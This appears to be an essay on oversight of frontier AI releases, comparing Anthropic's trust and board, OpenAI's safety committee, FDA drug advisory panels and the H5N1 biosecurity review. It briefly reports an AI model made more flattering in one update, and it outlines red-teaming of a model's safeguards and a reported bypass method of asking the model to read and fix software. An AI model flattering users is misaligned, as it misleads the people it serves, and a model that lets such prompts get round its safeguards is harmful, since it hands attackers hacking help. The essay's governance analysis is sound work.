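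OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the day after California sued. If the SSC had a role in clearing the model, a useful public account would explain what kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release and how OpenAI fixed the problem.

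## Anthropic's trust and board

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose most of the company's directors. Unlike OpenAI's committee, which can stop a launch, the trustees do not rule on individual models. Anthropic hopes that directors chosen by people with no share in the profits will supervise management with the public in mind.

### How the Trust chooses directors

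Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public's interests alongside shareholders'. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the company argued that this permission was not enough. Shareholders normally elect directors and can remove or sue them, but the public cannot. Directors can therefore legally put safety ahead of profit, but they have little incentive to do so.

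Anthropic's remedy was to create a shareholder with no financial stake. The Trust holds Class T stock, a special class that pays nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. At first they could choose one of five, with a plan to reach three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Stokel-Walker reports that they can now appoint and remove four of seven. They also receive advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business, but this notice does not give them a right to object.

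Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, which means that its trustees manage it to serve a goal, whereas most trusts exist to benefit particular people. Its goal is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

The Trust is designed to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year-long search. They included Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's Foundation in 2026, and Neil Buddy Shah, a global health executive who still chairs the Trust. The trustees now choose their own successors in consultation with the company, according to Anthropic's announcement of the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. The trustees later chose Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

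Anthropic announced that in April 2026 the trustees used their main power, electing directors, to put Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves and would have to work through the directors they elect.

In the 2023 account, Anthropic expected the trustees to agree on most changes to the Trust with either the board or the other shareholders. But it added "failsafe" provisions that let a supermajority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained seats. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, objected that the company had not published the details and that shareholders could apparently overrule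 or abolish the Trust.

### The founders' share

Anthropic disclosed much more when it prepared to go public. It filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares on 19 November. The prospectus sets out five classes of stock, only one of which is for sale, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Founder LLC, a company that belongs to Anthropic's seven co-founders, holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and selling more Class A shares does not reduce that percentage. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of the seven can decide, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports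 that if the founders cannot reach a majority, their votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders.

The trustees can elect four directors, and the founders' 50.1% normally decides who fills the other three seats. Outside investors therefore cannot force a launch by voting in friendlier directors, which is valuable protection against commercial pressure.

It offers less protection against pressure from management. Amodei and his sister Daniela are both founders, and she is the company's president and chairs its board. A group that includes the top managers therefore elects three of the seven directors who supervise management. The Trust's majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using that exemption to put Daniela Amodei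 on the committee.

The founders may also be able to overrule the trustees. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the prospectus, concludes that they can do so together with employees, who hold Class E shares that carry votes on certain special matters. Employees who side with the founders therefore have a formal vote, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat the directors in 2023. A partial safeguard is that employees get Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

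This balance will change as the founders leave. The Class F and Class E shares will eventually expire, and thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic after that. The board would then divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

### Who decides on a release

None of these voting rules specifies who may approve a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate in the prospectus to defer such decisions to the board. According to Popular AI, the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or setting strategy.

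In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence" on the way to transformative AI. It gave deploying a particular system as an example of a decision in which directors could weigh the public's interests. But this expectation does not require management to bring a model to the board. A prospectus is also written for investors, and a company can set out its operating procedures elsewhere.

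Anthropic keeps its procedures in the Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. The version that it adopted in October 2024 assigned the roles as follows:

| Who | Role in a release | Role in changing the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Decides, with the Responsible Scaling Officer | Proposes |
| Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff | Decides, with the chief executive | Proposes |
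| Experts inside and outside the company | Consulted, and in high-stakes cases probably before the decision | None specified |
| Board of directors | Told before the release goes ahead | Decides |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Told before the release goes ahead | Consulted |

Under these rules, management judged its own product. Anthropic had that month named Jared Kaplan, one of its seven founders, as Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and the trustees would receive the decision and its supporting evidence before a launch. Directors who objected could pressure the chief executive, whom they can dismiss, but the procedure did not require him to wait for their reply.

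The board had more power over the policy itself. Anthropic's chief executive needed the directors' approval to change a threshold, whereas OpenAI's chief executive has the final say.

The table shows the arrangement before February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped an earlier pledge to pause. The new version relies heavily on Risk Reports, in which the company describes the dangers of its models and what it is doing about them. It provides for outside experts to review these reports in some circumstances. The reviewers can criticize a report and expose weak reasoning, but their role does not include approving a launch.

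The board now also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. It is unclear whether they can hold back a model's release or only ask questions about it. If Anthropic has a rule like the one that lets OpenAI's committee halt releases, it could remove much of the doubt by publishing it.

### Limited access to Mythos Preview

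In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave selected organizations access through its cybersecurity programme, Project Glasswing, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The company had concluded that no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

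Anthropic appears to have chosen the restriction itself. It gave up sales of its most capable model, at least for a while, which is some evidence that its management will accept a costly limit on a release. It is unclear who made the decision or whether the directors or trustees pressed for it. The decision to let staff use Mythos Preview internally after the 24-hour check is better documented, and it went through the company's research leadership.

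The limit on public access lasted less than three months after the announcement. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. It released the more capable Mythos 5 alongside it. This was a staged release, and Anthropic moved to the next stage because it believed it now had the safeguards it had lacked in April. It also had an obvious commercial reason to reach that conclusion.

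### The suspension of Fable 5

In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to get around the new safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would, so it monitored use closely and kept customers' data for 30 days, which some customers disliked.

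Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

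The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut them off too because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The Trust had no formal part in the government's decision to order the suspension or the company's decision about how to comply, and neither the trustees nor the directors could have overruled the order.

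The government did not explain its concern in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some software and fix any flaws. Such a request is awkward to block because defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it. Researchers at Amazon reportedly discovered the method, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anonymous sources suggested that officials feared a group linked to China might use the method to reach the abilities of Mythos 5, on which Fable 5 is built.

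Anthropic replied that the demonstration had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, and that rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them without any trick. It argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

If Anthropic described the evidence correctly, the hold was probably unnecessary. But a method that found minor flaws in a demonstration might still find serious ones, and officials may have known something they did not share. Without the government's evidence, outsiders cannot determine whether the hold was needed. A review body required to publish its reasons would have left a better record, even if it had reached the same decision.

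The government eased the controls in steps. On 27 June Anthropic announced that it could restore Mythos 5 to a limited group, which The Next Web describes as trusted partners in cyber defence. On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Tom Brown, an Anthropic founder, that the company no longer needed a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models. The controls had lasted 18 days. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, with reduced usage limits for the first week.

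Both sides were under pressure to settle. Anthropic's customers were turning to other suppliers, and its representatives spent much of June arguing their case in Washington. Some news outlets thought the government gave way because of industry criticism and fear that foreign rivals would catch up, but officials did not offer that explanation.

Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The June order was binding and fast, but on Anthropic's account it came with no written evidence, and the company learned of it only when it had to comply.

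### How independent the trustees are

Stokel-Walker quotes Frazier as calling the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Frazier thought the founders' involvement could help preserve the company's mission, or raise doubts about whether the trustees are independent of the people they indirectly supervise.

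Anthropic answered the financial part of this concern when it announced Bernanke's appointment. The trustees own no shares in the company and receive none of its profits, and Anthropic describes them as independent of management and investors. By contrast, The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that each founder held more than 240 million Class A shares at the end of September 2026, although the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. The trustees also differ from OpenAI's safety committee, which has three members who sit on the company's own board.

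Trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic can still be inclined to agree with it. Anthropic chose the first trustees and they chose the next ones, with the company having a say each time and no outsider nominating anyone. A group that selects its own members this way may gradually fill with people who already believe in the company, and Cass Sunstein's work on like-minded groups suggests that discussion would make them more certain of that belief.

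Expertise is another concern. In thezvi's view, the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The first trustees included Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, but Cuéllar is known for law and Bernanke for economics. Anthropic says it wants a wide range of expertise and that Bernanke will help it anticipate AI's effects on jobs and economies. This is a reasonable defence when trustees are appointing directors, since a former central banker can tell whether a candidate is likely to stand up to a chief executive. It is weaker when they are reviewing how those directors have done, because if the directors let a dangerous model through and nothing went wrong, only a trustee who understood the evidence would notice.

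### Replacing directors or stopping a launch

Suppose that Calder, the invented company with the model Heron, had a trust like Anthropic's instead of its review panel. The trustees learn on 29 May that Heron will go on sale on 1 June, and they dislike the evidence. They can call the directors. They can also remove four of them, but they would then need replacements willing to order a hold, and Heron would probably be on sale before the new directors met. If Calder had published the weights by then, a hold would come too late.

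The trustees' power therefore has to work mostly in advance, through directors' desire to keep their seats. That incentive is weak for rare disasters. Say a director believes that Heron has a 2% chance of causing serious harm, and that the trustees would remove her in half of the cases where it did. Approving the launch then carries a 1% risk to her seat, while opposing it means a quarrel with management this week. Because she can lose her seat only once, the risk to it is the same whether the harm would affect a hundred people or a million.

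Members of a committee that can stop a launch have a reason not to, because they are blamed for a delay immediately and can seldom prove that it prevented any harm. They can still ask for something small, such as two more weeks of tests. But if Anthropic's trustees removed directors over one model, that would be as drastic as OpenAI's dismissal of Altman, and the founders and employees might vote against them.

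The Trust's oversight is broader because well-chosen directors can ask at any time about security, internal use and tests like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. Management cannot avoid their questions by calling a new model an update. This oversight depends much more on choosing directors who care about the answers than on threatening to remove them.

Anthropic could have both kinds of protection without changing its charter. The four directors chosen by the trustees are a majority of the board, so they could presumably pass a rule that no model above a set level of capability goes on sale until the safety and risk committee approves it. The trustees cannot order the directors to pass this rule, but they can ask candidates for the next vacancy whether they would vote for it.

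## Drug advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. On difficult applications, the agency can first ask a panel of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public and vote, though the vote is not binding. These panels have voted on hundreds of products under fairly uniform rules and left transcripts, so researchers know far more about them than about any AI company's safety board.

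### From application to vote

The FDA has a separate committee for each field, such as cancer drugs or heart devices, and chooses the members itself. Members serve for one to four years, according to the FDA, and anyone can nominate a candidate. Most are academic researchers or practising doctors, and most committees also have a consumer representative. The agency may add temporary members for a particular meeting, such as patients or specialists in the disease.

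Before the meeting, the company and the FDA's staff prepare briefing papers on the trial results, the proposed label and the plans for monitoring the drug after launch. The FDA also writes the questions for the committee. In *Comments at the FDA's Public Meeting*, Public Citizen complained that the public typically gets the papers only two business days ahead, and asked for five to seven.

The meeting usually lasts a day. The company and the FDA present their cases, the panel questions them, and members of the public, often patients, can speak. The members then discuss and vote on each question put to them, such as whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Afterwards they explain their votes, which the FDA does not have to follow.

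The separate presentations are valuable because FDA staff and the company often interpret the same trial differently, and the panel can see where they disagree. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, relies on files that the company's own staff prepare. FDA panel members can also notice what both sides left out. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, by Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou, describes the FDA's consultation of a panel about the Lap-Band, a weight-loss device. Some members warned that following patients for two years was too short, and complications often appeared only after about ten years.

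### How often the FDA follows its panels

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 at which panels voted on drugs, devices and other products. The FDA departed from the panel's recommendation 22% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases, it was more restrictive after a favourable vote, and in the rest it was less restrictive after an unfavourable one. The FDA departed from recommendations more often when the panel was divided.

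*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found that the FDA's actions matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88%. But when the FDA and a committee disagreed about a new drug, the FDA was usually more permissive, which seems to contradict the earlier finding.

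Most of the difference comes from when the researchers checked the outcome. Zhang and colleagues followed each product for one year, whereas Daval and colleagues also looked at every drug's status in November 2022:

| When Daval and colleagues checked | New drugs approved after a positive vote | New drugs approved after a negative vote |
|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 8 of 66 (12%) |
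| 30 November 2022 | 142 of 147 (97%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

After one year, 22 drugs with a positive vote were still waiting and eight with a negative vote were on the market. So 73% of the disagreements were on the restrictive side, close to the 75% in the earlier study. By 2022 the FDA had approved most of the drugs that had been waiting, and also more of those the panels had opposed. (The second row leaves out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced.)

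When the FDA approves a drug several years after a negative vote, it may not be overriding the panel, because the company may have produced better evidence since. For drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. Six drugs received a negative vote from their first panel and a positive vote from a second before they were approved. Usually, though, the FDA did not ask the panel again, so the members who had objected never judged the new evidence.

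In some cases, the FDA more clearly overrode its panels. Panels voted to delay approval of the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib until trial results arrived, but the FDA approved both before it had the results.

### Why agreement does not show influence

The FDA's decisions match its advisers' recommendations 88% of the time. The agency may be following their advice, or it may reach the same conclusions on its own. Daval and colleagues add a third possibility, that the FDA arranges the meeting to favour the decision it already wants. The agency chooses which drugs go to a panel, who sits on it and how to word the questions.

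Suppose that the FDA's staff and an advisory panel, working separately, would agree on 84 of 100 drugs because the trial data clearly support one decision. If the agency ignores the panel, its decisions will still match 84% of the panel's votes. If it defers to the panel in half of the other 16 cases, they will match 92%. Changing those eight decisions does a lot of good if the panel is right, but the agreement rate is only slightly higher than it would be if the agency ignored the panel.

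The FDA could settle this by recording its own decision before the committee votes. Its briefing papers sometimes show what staff think, but staff can disagree, and the official who makes the final decision may not have written them.

The effect of public pressure is hard to measure for a similar reason. Zhang and colleagues found no link between the FDA's departures from its panels' advice and public speakers, media coverage or members' conflicts of interest. That is mildly reassuring, but a moving speech might sway both the panel and the agency, and the study would then record only that they agreed. Citeline's survey article *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea* reports that some officials and panel members worried that the patients who testify are mostly those whom the drug helped.

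### Whether the panels are right

*Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) estimates the panels' accuracy with a statistical model, because nobody can observe how a rejected drug would have performed in ordinary use. It uses transcripts and votes from 2007 to 2020 to infer how members learned from the answers they heard and how much they disliked each kind of error. In the model, seven of fifteen committees had a better than 80% chance of reaching the correct recommendation, and four had less than a 50% chance.

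Each of those four did very well at one task, such as approving good products, and badly at the other. Differences in the members' preferences explained almost all of their low scores, and the quality of their information very little. A committee that would much rather reject ten good drugs than approve one bad one will score poorly on this measure, even if it does what it intends. The estimates depend on the model's assumptions, but they support the earlier argument that expertise does not settle how to weigh a harmful release against a needless hold.

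The meetings also appear to improve the panels' recommendations. When Canen and Iaryczower used the model to simulate panels with half the time for discussion, or none, the recommendations generally became much less accurate. Reading the papers was a poor substitute for questioning the company and the FDA's specialists. A reviewer who gets an AI company's evidence file but no time with its engineers is in a similar position.

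### Voting one by one or all at once

Until August 2007, panel members voted aloud in turn, each explaining their vote before the next person spoke. The FDA worried that early votes would sway later ones and switched to simultaneous voting, usually by electronic button. Members now explain their votes only after the count.

*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) used the change to estimate how often members had voted against their own judgment to follow earlier voters. About half of members were willing to do this if enough earlier votes went the other way, and temporary members did it more than regular ones. About 9% of all votes under the old system were cast this way. On a panel of eleven, that is about one vote per question, which could decide a close result. Following earlier voters also violates the independence that the jury theorem requires.

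Chan and Markou think herding is only part of the explanation. They studied 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016 and found that the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26% after the change. They also used software to measure how widely the words in each transcript ranged in meaning. Discussions became broader after 2007, talking time became more equal, and members asked one another more questions. The broader discussions accounted for about half of the fall in unanimity, after adjusting for other factors. Discussions probably broadened because members could no longer hear others' votes before casting their own, so they had to find out what the others knew before the vote.

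The recommendations may also have improved. Manufacturers or the FDA later withdrew, for safety or effectiveness reasons, 6 of the 70 drugs (8.6%) that panels recommended and the FDA approved before the change, compared with 5 of 145 (3.4%) after it. Among drugs approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious safety notice, the share that later needed one fell from 33% to 9%. Panels recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so they had not simply become stricter.

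Still, every committee changed at the same time, so there was no comparison group. Eleven withdrawals are too few to establish a trend, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in the same period. It also attached warnings at approval to a larger share of drugs, 77 of 145 after the change compared with 27 of 70 before. The added warnings would leave fewer risky drugs without one, whether the panels spotted the risks or the agency had become more cautious for other reasons.

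People who speak early can still influence a vote when the ballot is secret. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined divided votes on a heart-device panel and found that members who spoke later were more likely to be in the minority, even when everyone voted simultaneously. An AI review panel could easily rotate the speaking order, as well as collect votes simultaneously.

### Members with financial ties

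Experts who understand a new drug have often worked for a company that makes drugs. Peter Lurie, who heads the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer advocacy group, told the FDA in 2024 that his 2006 article had found only a "small" relationship between certain conflicts of interest and how committee members voted. A larger study, *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), found that members whose only tie was to the drug's sponsor were more likely to vote for the drug, but that members who also had ties to the sponsor's competitors showed no such bias.

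Excluding everyone with a tie could also deprive a panel of useful knowledge. Chan and Markou found that panels with larger declared conflicts had somewhat broader discussions, probably because the FDA lets a conflicted person serve only when it badly needs that person's expertise. This suggests that AI panels should have stricter rules for reviewers who advise only the developer under review than for those who have worked with several developers. Neither kind of reviewer should vote if they hold valuable shares in the developer.

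### Eteplirsen and the patients' campaign

Duchenne muscular dystrophy destroys the muscles of boys who cannot make enough of the protein dystrophin, and most die young. Sarepta Therapeutics developed eteplirsen for the roughly 13% of patients whose genetic mutation the drug could help to bypass. The main evidence for the drug came from twelve boys, whom Sarepta compared with similar patients from earlier records because it had no lasting placebo group.

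Hundreds of people attended the panel's meeting in April 2016, and more than fifty spoke, mostly in favour of the drug. Parents described sons who could still lift a cup or walk when other boys their age could not. Some of these boys may have benefited, but comparing a small group with past patients could not rule out that the boys had stronger muscles to begin with, or that their families pushed them harder in the walking tests.

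The panel voted seven to three, with three abstentions, that the study had not shown eteplirsen to be effective. The FDA's own reviewers had reached the same conclusion. But Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, favoured accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market if it improves a biological measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Additional tests found that dystrophin had risen from an average of about 0.16% of the normal level to 0.44%. Woodcock thought that was enough, but Ellis Unger, a senior official under her, thought it was far too little to help anyone and formally appealed against her decision.

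The FDA commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock, and the agency approved eteplirsen in September 2016. It required Sarepta to run another trial to confirm the benefit, but the original 2021 deadline passed without a result.

The patients' campaign probably made the override easier, though Woodcock gave scientific reasons for it and knew the disease well. She could also argue that a needless delay would be especially cruel to boys who were losing muscle every month. But families spent money on an unproven drug, and the boys had to have weekly infusions of it. Delay harms people with a progressive disease, so these families had little reason to become less urgent in the time that Madison hoped a small body would give people to cool down.

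### Aducanumab and the unasked question

Biogen's drug aducanumab removes clumps of the protein amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 after an early analysis predicted they would fail. When more data arrived, one trial showed slightly slower mental decline at the highest dose, while the other showed no benefit.

In November 2020, the FDA asked its panel about the drug. Biogen and the FDA had combined their briefing papers into one document, which leaned towards approval, though an FDA statistician argued against approval in an appendix. The panel sided with the statistician. Ten members rejected the successful trial as primary evidence of effectiveness, one was uncertain and none accepted it.

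The FDA granted aducanumab accelerated approval anyway in June 2021, because the drug reduced amyloid. The panel never got to vote on that reason. Similarly, Axon's ethics board had not reviewed the drones for schools that the company announced. An official who can change the grounds for a release after the vote can get around even a well-run panel, unless the rules require a second vote on the new grounds.

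Three panel members resigned. Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions* quotes one of them, Aaron Kesselheim, as calling the approval "the worst approval decision that the FDA has made that I can remember". Kesselheim later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues. His experience gives him a stake in the subject, though anyone can check the study's counts against public records.

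Many doctors refused to prescribe aducanumab, which initially cost about $56,000 a year, and several large hospitals would not give it to patients. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. Biogen earned only about $3 million from the drug in 2021 and announced in January 2024 that it was discontinuing it.

Biogen's decision to give up aducanumab is only some evidence that the FDA was wrong to approve it, although Goizueta Business School treats it as proof. The drug was not selling, and poor sales do not show that a drug fails to work. A similar drug, lecanemab, later slowed decline modestly in a clearer trial, so removing amyloid was a reasonable aim. The panel was right about the evidence it had in 2020, but that does not show whether aducanumab helped anybody.

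### What the public "no" achieved

The panel could not stop either drug, but its objections were public before the FDA acted. Everyone deciding whether to prescribe, supply or pay for aducanumab could read them. Many doctors would have had doubts anyway because one of the two trials had failed, but a hospital can refuse an approved drug more confidently when ten of the FDA's eleven advisers have rejected the main evidence for it. The resignations then kept the dispute in the news.

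The vote on eteplirsen had less effect. Some insurers refused at first to pay for the drug, but Sarepta still sold about $155 million worth in 2017. Duchenne families had no good alternative, and covering a few hundred boys was a much smaller problem for insurers than covering a million or more Alzheimer's patients would have been.

A negative vote can also help agency staff who oppose an approval. Unger could cite the panel when he opposed his superior, and Califf had to explain in writing why he let the approval stand. At OpenAI, employees who disagree with a release can ask for a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, but customers and journalists cannot.

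A panel's warning is sometimes set aside and proves correct years later. The first panel on the diet drug lorcaserin voted against it in 2010, partly because of tumours in rats. A second panel supported it in 2012, and the FDA approved it. In 2020 the agency asked the manufacturer to withdraw it after a large trial found more cancers among people who took it. Because the first discussion was public, anyone can see that reviewers had noticed the cancer risk and later judged it acceptable.

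### The retreat from panels and their return

Daval and colleagues found that drug panels met 50 times in 2012, but only 18 times in each of 2020 and 2021. Craven reported in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (2022) that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone before a panel fell from 59% to 6% in about a decade. A 2007 law requires the agency either to consult a panel about a drug with a new active ingredient or to give its reasons for not doing so, which evidently takes much less work.

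In 2025 the FDA's new leaders were openly hostile to the advisory committees. The commissioner, Marty Makary, announced that drug company employees could no longer serve as official panel members, except where the law required them. The head of the drug centre, George Tidmarsh, said of panels on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed", according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. He seemed to retreat within days, and the agency said it would decide case by case, as BioSpace reported in *FDA Flip-Flops on Scrapping Adcomms*.

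BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cited a count by the investment bank Jefferies, which found that the FDA held seven meetings that year and departed from the vote three times. Two of the three departures were approvals after a negative vote. The rate of departure for 2020 to 2024 was 16%. If that rate still held, three or more departures in seven would happen by chance about 9% of the time, so the count does not prove that the agency had become less willing to follow the votes.

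The FDA also held "expert panels" on antidepressants in pregnancy and on menopause treatments, which medical experts criticized as one-sided. The panels looked like outside review to the public, but without balanced membership, the agency could get the answer it wanted by choosing speakers who would give it.

Critics of the older system had reasonable complaints too. Fierce Biotech's *FDA to end 9-month advisory committee drought with April review* quotes a senior official who said meetings were slow and costly, some members had not read the papers, and companies worked hard to choose which patients spoke. The FDA could fix much of this by giving members more time, paying for independent patient speakers and dropping members who don't prepare, whereas abolishing the meetings would also remove the public record.

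On 30 April 2026, the first drug panel to meet in nine months voted six to three against AstraZeneca's breast cancer drug camizestrant and seven to one for a new use of another AstraZeneca drug, according to McKenzie's *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*. Makary left soon afterwards, and his temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, wanted more panels. But the agency had let committee membership shrink. BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms* noted that the committee due to review two cell and gene therapies in late July had only four standing members, and the FDA did not have to name the others until two days before the meetings.

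Reviving the committees has not guaranteed caution either. In July 2026 a panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides (short chains of amino acids that some people take to try to improve their health). Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, wrote that they lacked substantive evidence of benefits and safety, and called the vote a victory for health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s agenda. The week before, FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. It is unclear whether those conflicts affected the vote.

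The leadership changed again on 1 December, when Sara Brenner returned as acting commissioner. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported that some analysts now expect no permanent head for the rest of Donald Trump's term. Each new commissioner can call more or fewer panels. An AI company that wanted its review panel to outlast a change of chief executive would need a fixed trigger for meetings and members whose terms did not depend on the chief executive.

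### How far the comparison with AI goes

Drug panels usually have evidence from controlled trials, in which some patients get the drug and others get a placebo or an existing treatment. AI developers can run similar trials for a few questions, such as whether volunteers with a chatbot perform a harmless laboratory task better than volunteers without one. They can't run a trial to learn how often criminals will use a model to attack hospitals. A panel reviewing a frontier model would often have to rely on simulations and expert guesses, which leaves more room for members' values to influence their judgment.

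Most of a drug's risks fall on the people who take it, who can consent after talking to a doctor, but a frontier model can harm people who never use it. This supports reviewing models more strictly than drugs, even though the evidence about models is usually worse.

The FDA's final decision has force because selling unapproved drugs is illegal. Without that ban, Sarepta would have had little reason to wait for a panel. Frontier models mostly face no such ban, although some people have proposed licensing them. Approval is also valuable to a drug company because its patents stop rivals from selling the same drug for years. A delay uses up some of that time, but competitors still cannot copy the drug in the meantime. An AI developer that waits two years for better evidence may find its model obsolete and learn that several rivals have released equally dangerous ones.

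Drugs also change much less than models do. A pill approved in 2016 contains the same molecule ten years later, whereas OpenAI made GPT-4o much more flattering in one update. A panel that copied the FDA's schedule would spend months reviewing a version that customers might use for only a few weeks. An AI panel would therefore need quick reviews for small updates and a clear rule for what counts as small.

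An AI panel could more easily copy the FDA's two briefing papers. The developer would write one and outside testers the other, and the panel would publish its questions, votes and reasons. But a negative vote would not restrain a developer as the vote on aducanumab restrained Biogen, because most people can use a chatbot without a doctor prescribing it or an insurer paying for it. The nearest equivalents to doctors and insurers are cloud companies that host models, businesses that buy them for their staff, and insurers that cover those businesses. If they agreed beforehand to pause purchases after a negative vote, an advisory panel could cost a developer sales even though it could not forbid the release.

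## The US biosecurity board and the H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams of scientists made a dangerous bird flu virus spread between mammals, and a US government advisory board had to decide whether they should publish the details. A published method, like published model weights, cannot be taken back. The board first advised the journals to leave the details out, then reversed that advice about three months later. Members on both sides have since explained their views in public.

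### A board without legal power

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on legitimate biological research that somebody could misuse. It has up to 25 voting members from fields such as microbiology, public health, national security, law enforcement and scientific publishing. Fifteen federal agencies also send non-voting members, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*.

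The board had no legal authority to stop or change a publication (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). It could only make recommendations to the government, which could then ask the authors and journals to follow them.

The H5N1 virus rarely infects people, but about 60% of those with a confirmed infection had died. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's, based in Wisconsin and Tokyo, wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily. Each team produced a version that passed through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for people in flu research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both studies. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

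Accounts differ on how the papers reached the board. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who sat on the board, recalls in the memoir *H5N1* that somebody showed them to White House security staff, who alerted the health department. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research* reports that the journals' editors requested the review. In both accounts, the review began only because someone noticed the danger in a finished paper.

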